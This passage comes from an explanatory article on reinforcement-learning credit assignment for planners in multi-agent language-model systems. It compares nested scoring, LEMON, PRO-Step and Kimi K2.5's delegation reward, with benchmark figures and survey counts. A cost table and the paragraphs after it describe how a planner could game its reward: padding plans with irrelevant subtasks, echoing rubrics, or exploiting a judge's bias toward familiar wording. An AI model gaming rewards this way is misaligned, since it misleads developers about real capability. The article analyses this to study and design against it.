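The overall average is 1/2, so a flat reward would give every success +1/2, including B's only one, and every failure −1/2. Under the nested method, training discourages B even though one of its runs succeeded. It credits that success to the arrangement, which gets +2/3 because B's average was only 1/3 (ignoring a small deduction for the number of executor calls).

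B's three flat scores also average −1/6, so B ranks the same under both methods over these three runs. The nested method helps because ordinary training would often try B only once, and a lucky success would then make B look good. If A succeeds two times in three and B one time in three, A scores higher than B 44% of the time after one run each, 68% after three and 87% after eight. Repeating runs means testing fewer decompositions, since the same 64 runs could have tested 64 different ones once each.

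The paper tests each change to the planner on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and travel planning. A planner that made all its decisions at once and received a shared reward averaged 48.5. Splitting the work into two stages raised the average to 49.2, and giving the second stage information about how well the available executors suited each subtask raised it to 49.6. Scoring the two stages separately produced the largest gain, raising the average to 51.9. All versions used the same number of training runs. Separate scoring helped more on the two benchmarks that resembled the training tasks (3.4 points) than on the other six (2.0 points).

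*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* also compares this method with one based on LEMON, a 2026 method that changes one part of a plan, reruns it and credits the difference to that part. The LEMON-based version averaged 49.2, compared with 51.5 for the final nested system, which also discourages unnecessary calls. Part of that gap comes from the planner's design, because the LEMON-based version's planner made all its decisions at once. A similar planner without the edits scored 48.5, so the edits added 0.7 points. They changed only dependencies and forms of cooperation, not the wording of subtasks.

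The nested method separates credit for two kinds of planning decision, but its executors are six small models that are never trained on the results, so it doesn't fully divide credit between planner and executor. Because the executors stay fixed, a decomposition's value doesn't shift with changes in their ability. However, the method doesn't address how an executor should learn when the planner assigns it the wrong subtask.

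The reward doesn't require the planner to split the question, either. When each subtask went to one executor, the trained planner still averaged 50.4 with 1.68 executor calls per question, so at least about a third of the questions must have had only one subtask. The best executor working alone averaged 39.2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from restating the question or choosing a suitable executor rather than from decomposition.

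### What each method costs and trusts

Running plans usually takes most of the compute in training, so the methods differ greatly in how much compute they use. For each method, the table shows what it needs to score the planner's work on one training question and one way a planner could exploit the reward.

| Method | Work needed | What the reward trusts | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | One answer and one verdict per subquestion | A small model's report on each answer | Ask easy, irrelevant subquestions |
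| Hussain and colleagues | 6 plans with web searches, but no reports | Similarity to a generated rubric, and the plan's structure | Echo the rubric and add links |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 8 complete trees of agents, with a check on every subtask | Software or a GPT-5-mini judge | Add trivial subtasks when the bonus is on |
| *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* | 64 complete runs | A check of the final result | Use plans that succeed for the wrong reason |

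The nested method relies least on judges but uses the most compute, with full training taking about 410,000 complete runs. Its advantage is that the planner is rewarded for irrelevant subtasks or extra links only if they improve the final result. But the method still accepts the plan about construction dates, and 64 runs would not reveal the mistake.

Repeated runs also provide no information when every run fails, because all the decompositions then get the same score. This happened with travel planning, where the executors almost never produced a plan that met every requirement. The paper therefore gives partial marks during training for the share of requirements met. The reward then depends less on complete success, but more on how the requirements are divided up.

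Scoring the plan directly avoids both the expense and the all-failures problem. In principle, a good enough judge would also catch the plan about construction dates. But training scores the planner's work with that judge thousands of times, so the planner can learn to exploit weaknesses that would hardly matter in an ordinary evaluation. For example, a judge that scores familiar wording slightly too high may rank ten systems fairly well and still teach a planner to use familiar wording.

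Combining both kinds of score helps only if they are weighted correctly, since in PRO-Step a flawed step with good results could still outrank a sound one. The Shapley value is a more principled way to divide a joint result, but computing it requires results for many combinations of agents, which again multiplies the number of runs.

### How little research gives credit to the planner

Zhang's survey of multi-agent training covers work up to 4 May 2026. Of its 84 entries, which include benchmarks and background papers, 23 give individual agents a reward or other training signal, and only 8 give one to the orchestrator. Most of those 8 adjust the design of the whole system, and only Kimi's system, Puppeteer and WideSeek-R1 clearly train the orchestrator's own decisions. Zhang selected the entries by hand, so the counts don't cover the whole field, and they exclude the nested method, which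 appeared months later.

A later survey by the same author, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), covers credit assignment for language models in general, up to 31 July 2026. Of the 56 core methods it identifies, 21 concern reasoning by a single model, 31 concern agents that act in an environment, and only 4 concern several agents. In a closer reading of 42 of these papers, 7 dealt with how one agent's action changes what another agent does next. Planners depend on this effect because they influence the answer only through other agents.

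The gap exists partly because the decision to delegate is hard to score. If an orchestrator launches a helper and the run succeeds, the record doesn't show whether it would have succeeded without the helper. Zhang points out that ordinary training runs can't show this unless they include both delegating and not delegating from the same starting point.

According to Zhang's later survey, such a comparison is valid only if the system returns to the same state, makes a different choice, and continues under the same conditions. Copying the earlier text may not restore that state, since a file, a web page or another hidden part of it may have changed. The nested method meets this requirement easily because the planner makes all its decisions before any executor starts. Meeting it would be much harder for a planner that works in rounds while its executors edit files or make bookings, because each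 comparison would require undoing their work first.

Moonshot instead rewarded delegation directly when it trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator. Zhang gives the reward as

*R* = *r*(performance) + λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish).

The first term rewards the result of the task, the second rewards working in parallel, and the third rewards helpers finishing their work. The parallel term encourages an orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate to start doing so. By itself, it would also encourage launching helpers that do nothing useful, which the finish term is meant to discourage. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the task result counted. Reducing them too abruptly could lead the orchestrator to stop delegating.

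Planners that work in rounds also have to decide when to stop asking subquestions, and Zhang found no method that explicitly trains this decision. Existing systems generally stop when an outside check accepts the answer or when they reach a fixed number of steps. A planner that always asks three unnecessary subquestions after finding the answer may therefore get the same reward as one that stops immediately.
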